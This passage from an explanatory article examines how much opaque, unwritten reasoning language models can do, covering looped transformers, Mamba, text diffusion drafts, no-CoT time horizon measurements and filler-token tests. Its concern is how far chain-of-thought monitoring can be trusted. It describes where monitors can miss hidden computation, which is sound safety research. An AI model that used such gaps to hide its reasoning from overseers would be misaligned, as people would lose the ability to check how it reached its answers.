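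These calculations assume that nobody can read the vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes attempts to translate them back into text. One attempt partly recovered the intermediate steps of mathematics problems from COCONUT and a similar model. A monitor could use a partial translation like this, but it can miss steps.

In the worst case, a recurrent network adds a step to the chain for every token. But Mamba's updates can be merged in pairs, and the results merged in pairs again, so a million tokens add about 20 levels of merging instead of a million steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer, and they say the same of Kimi-K3, a recent open model that uses a related kind of layer.

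Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, so a model that loops only a little stays within the usual range of depth, but one that runs the block a hundred times exceeds it.

The way a looped model stores its keys and values can affect its opaque depth more than the number of loops does. Normally, each layer reads only the keys and values that earlier tokens computed at the same depth. But if a model runs its block ten times per token and keeps only five sets of keys and values to save memory, the sixth run overwrites the first run's set. The next token's first run then reads the set from the previous token's sixth run. Each token therefore adds about five runs to the chain of serial computation, which is about 5,000 runs long after 1,000 tokens, even though each token gets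 only ten runs. Sheffield and colleagues note that opaque depth in such a design grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

Looping became a public issue with Astra. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), The Information first reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Fortune added that part of the model's chain of thought is therefore no longer in natural language. In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Raschka objects that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, as a larger ordinary model would.

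OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his full statement). This rules out a hundredfold increase in the depth of a pass but leaves room for a smaller one. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. If Pachocki meant depth per token, sharing keys and values between loops could still make the whole chain much longer.

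### Text diffusion and its drafts

Text diffusion models write a draft of many tokens at once and then revise the whole draft several times. Google's DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens. Each round passes on the current draft and, for each position, an average of the vectors of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The model can therefore carry information about several candidate tokens for one position from one round to the next without showing them in the draft.

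Engels and colleagues calculated a bound on DiffusionGemma's opaque depth for the maximum of 48 rounds. If nobody can read what passes between rounds, the bound is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model Google adapted to make DiffusionGemma. If people can read what passes between rounds, the longest opaque stretch covers only one round, and the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma's. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. If each round adds the same amount, this lowers the first bound to about 160,000 to 210,000, or eight to ten times Gemma's.

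To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited the vector at each position to either the eight most probable tokens or only those with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. With the 3% cutoff, most were the word that ended up at that position, a word from a nearby position or something similar. The eight most probable tokens included many that made no sense, because the model was often almost certain of one word and the other seven were arbitrary.

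This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma mostly passes on guesses about its final text rather than a separate line of reasoning. But the readable drafts don't give a step-by-step explanation of how the model arrives at an answer, because any token can change in any round and later words can influence earlier ones. Engels and colleagues also warn that other training, such as much more reinforcement learning, could make the vectors harder to read.

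Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as deep because its vectors are not tokens it learned from human text. Under their rules, a diffusion model that passes only a draft from round to round would be no deeper than an ordinary model. They expect translation of hidden vectors to become less reliable as models grow, so they do not lower a model's score when translation works today. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for the current DiffusionGemma. The higher figure is what the design would permit if the vectors stopped resembling words.

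### What models can do without writing

Depth sets only an upper limit on how many inference steps a model can chain in one pass. To measure what models achieve, Redwood Research tested 14 of them, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. For each model, Redwood fitted a curve of success rate against how long the tasks take people. It calls the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time the model's time horizon.

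*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Horizons have doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. One reason for caution is that, for some benchmarks, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate how long a person would take instead of timing people.

The researchers also measured difficulty without relying on human times. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini tried each question eight times, and they recorded the fewest reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. GPT-5.5 solved about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed 1,500 tokens. The token count at which models solve about half the questions doubled every 437 days, which is fairly close to the trend in human minutes.

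An earlier test on mathematics alone gave a similar result. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) found a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of nine months. With written reasoning, horizons on software tasks have doubled about every six months. Redwood Research's explanation for the difference is that most progress since GPT-4 has come from longer written reasoning rather than more reasoning in each pass.

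Astra does not fit the trend, but it is hard to say by how much. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks the researchers reused, which left few failures for fitting a curve. So they made up ten additional benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all ten. They also tried leaving out the benchmarks that were too easy.

| Calculation for Astra, short answers only | 50% success | 80% success |
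|---|---|---|
| Actual benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 60 seconds |
| With ten invented benchmarks added | 19 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Without the benchmarks that are too easy | 9 minutes | – |

The researchers think the true horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. A commenter on the post objected that the upper end comes from assuming that Astra would fail every task longer than two hours, which the data don't show. The objection is fair, and the data support little more than the claim that the horizon exceeds eight minutes. The task length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is more stable, at one to two minutes in both calculations, so Astra is much less reliable on long tasks than its 50% horizon suggests.

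A model does not have to write down steps it can take within a pass, so these results matter for whether people can treat its written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki's view that the ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

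### Human minutes are not serial steps

A horizon that doubles every 373 days grows more than a hundredfold in seven years. Even if it doubles every 691 days, the slow end of the interval, it grows 13-fold. Published layer counts have barely changed by comparison. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers in 2019, GPT-3 had 96 a year later, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 in 2026. Additional layers therefore cannot account for most of the growth.

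Some of Astra's horizon comes from work that people do serially and models do in parallel. The horizon ranges from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle in which each entry restricts the others, to 2.6 hours on a test of detecting sabotage in records of an AI agent's actions. A person has to read such a record from beginning to end, while a transformer processes all its tokens at once. The 2.6 hours mostly measure human reading time, so the 15 seconds on KenKen are probably a better guide to how much dependent reasoning Astra can do.

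Subramani's chained questions show the opposite mismatch. People who know the relevant facts could answer them in less than two minutes, but Astra, which has a horizon of half an hour, often gets the longest ones wrong. A model can therefore fail at a task much shorter than its horizon if each step depends on the one before.

Recall is another explanation. A model that has memorized a result does not have to derive it, as with the chess networks that learned from Stockfish's searches. Redwood Research acknowledges that its benchmarks include some factual questions. Astra scored 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5, and better knowledge could account for much of the difference.

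Knowledge is a less convincing explanation for Astra's largest gains.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles with a new rule each time | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The puzzles and causal questions depend mainly on information in the prompt, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* lists them among the tasks that need serial reasoning. Astra's results on them, together with its perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups, suggest that it also performs a larger number of dependent steps per forward pass. Its small gain on sudoku shows that this improvement has limits.

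### Why facts are hard to chain from memory

Models do worse when they have to recall each link. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions and 34% on the three-hop ones. If every hop failed equally often and independently, the two-hop score would imply about 46% on three hops. The third hop therefore seems harder than the others, although the two sets of questions may also differ in how obscure the facts are.

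The order in which a model stores facts could explain this. If the model retrieves the first fact in layer 50 but the second is available only in layer 20, it can't use the first to look up the second, because layer 20 has already run. If each of four facts is in one randomly chosen layer, the chance that they are in the right order is only 1 in 24.

A looped model runs its lower layers again after its upper ones, so it can still use facts stored in the lower layers. With two runs through the same layers, half of all possible orders of four facts work. Doubling the number of layers without looping would not help in this example, because the chance of the right order would still be 1 in 24. Actual models probably store many facts in several layers, which makes chains easier with or without loops. But the example shows how a looped model could chain more facts than an ordinary model of the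 same depth.

Subramani suggests that Astra's advantage over Sol comes from this kind of repeated access. A loop also passes on a whole vector, rather than the few bits in a written token. OpenAI attributes the advantage to Astra's greater intelligence, not recurrence. Subramani replies that intelligence is not a mechanism, and that something in the model must carry out the additional steps. His comparison cannot settle whether recurrence explains the advantage, because Astra and Sol differ in more than their architecture. Settling it would require comparing two models with the same training data and total depth, only one of which loops.

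### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens add positions but no depth in an ordinary transformer, so adding them is a way to test whether models lack room for parallel work. Greenblatt found that both filler tokens and repeating the problem improved recent models' mathematics scores. Repeating the problem can also help because tokens in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, while the causal mask prevents tokens in the first copy from attending to later ones.

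The study that estimated Astra's horizon added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, corrected for guessing.

| Benchmark | Score without fillers | 10 fillers | 100 fillers | 500 fillers | 1,000 fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| Hash calculations | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
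| GPQA Diamond | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Numerical questions about scheming | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

Adding 500 meaningless filler numbers eliminated about half of Astra's mistakes on competition mathematics. If Astra works like an ordinary transformer in this respect, it had enough depth for those problems but lacked room to work on their parts in parallel. Accuracy improved much less on hash calculations, in which each step scrambles the previous result, as one would expect if depth is the main obstacle there. Fillers can also make a model perform worse, as they did on the scheming questions.

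This test is less conclusive for Astra than for an ordinary model. If Astra's loops share keys and values across depths, each filler token also lengthens the serial chain, so the gain in mathematics could come from additional serial steps. But the earlier models in Greenblatt's tests also improved with fillers, so the effect does not depend on Astra's design.

### Do later layers build on earlier results?

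Each layer of an 80-layer model could in principle build on the one before, but evidence from 2025 suggests that most models did not use their layers this way. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts examined Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and found that layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than those in the first half. Skipping a layer in the second half also had much less effect on later computations and the model's predictions than skipping one in the first half. They found no evidence that models used their later layers to combine intermediate results on multi-hop questions.

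They also compared shallow and deep models by training linear maps from one model's vectors to the other's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 10 of a 20-layer model would correspond roughly to layer 20 of a 40-layer one. The deeper model seems to have spread the same computation over more layers, with smaller adjustments in each. If it had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, its later layers should have had no good match in the shallow model.

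This fits the star-graph experiments, in which small models did no better with two or four times as many layers. It also means that the number of layers is a poor predictor of how many dependent steps a model takes. If the models of 2025 left much of their depth unused, training a model to build on its own intermediate results could considerably lengthen its unwritten reasoning without adding layers.
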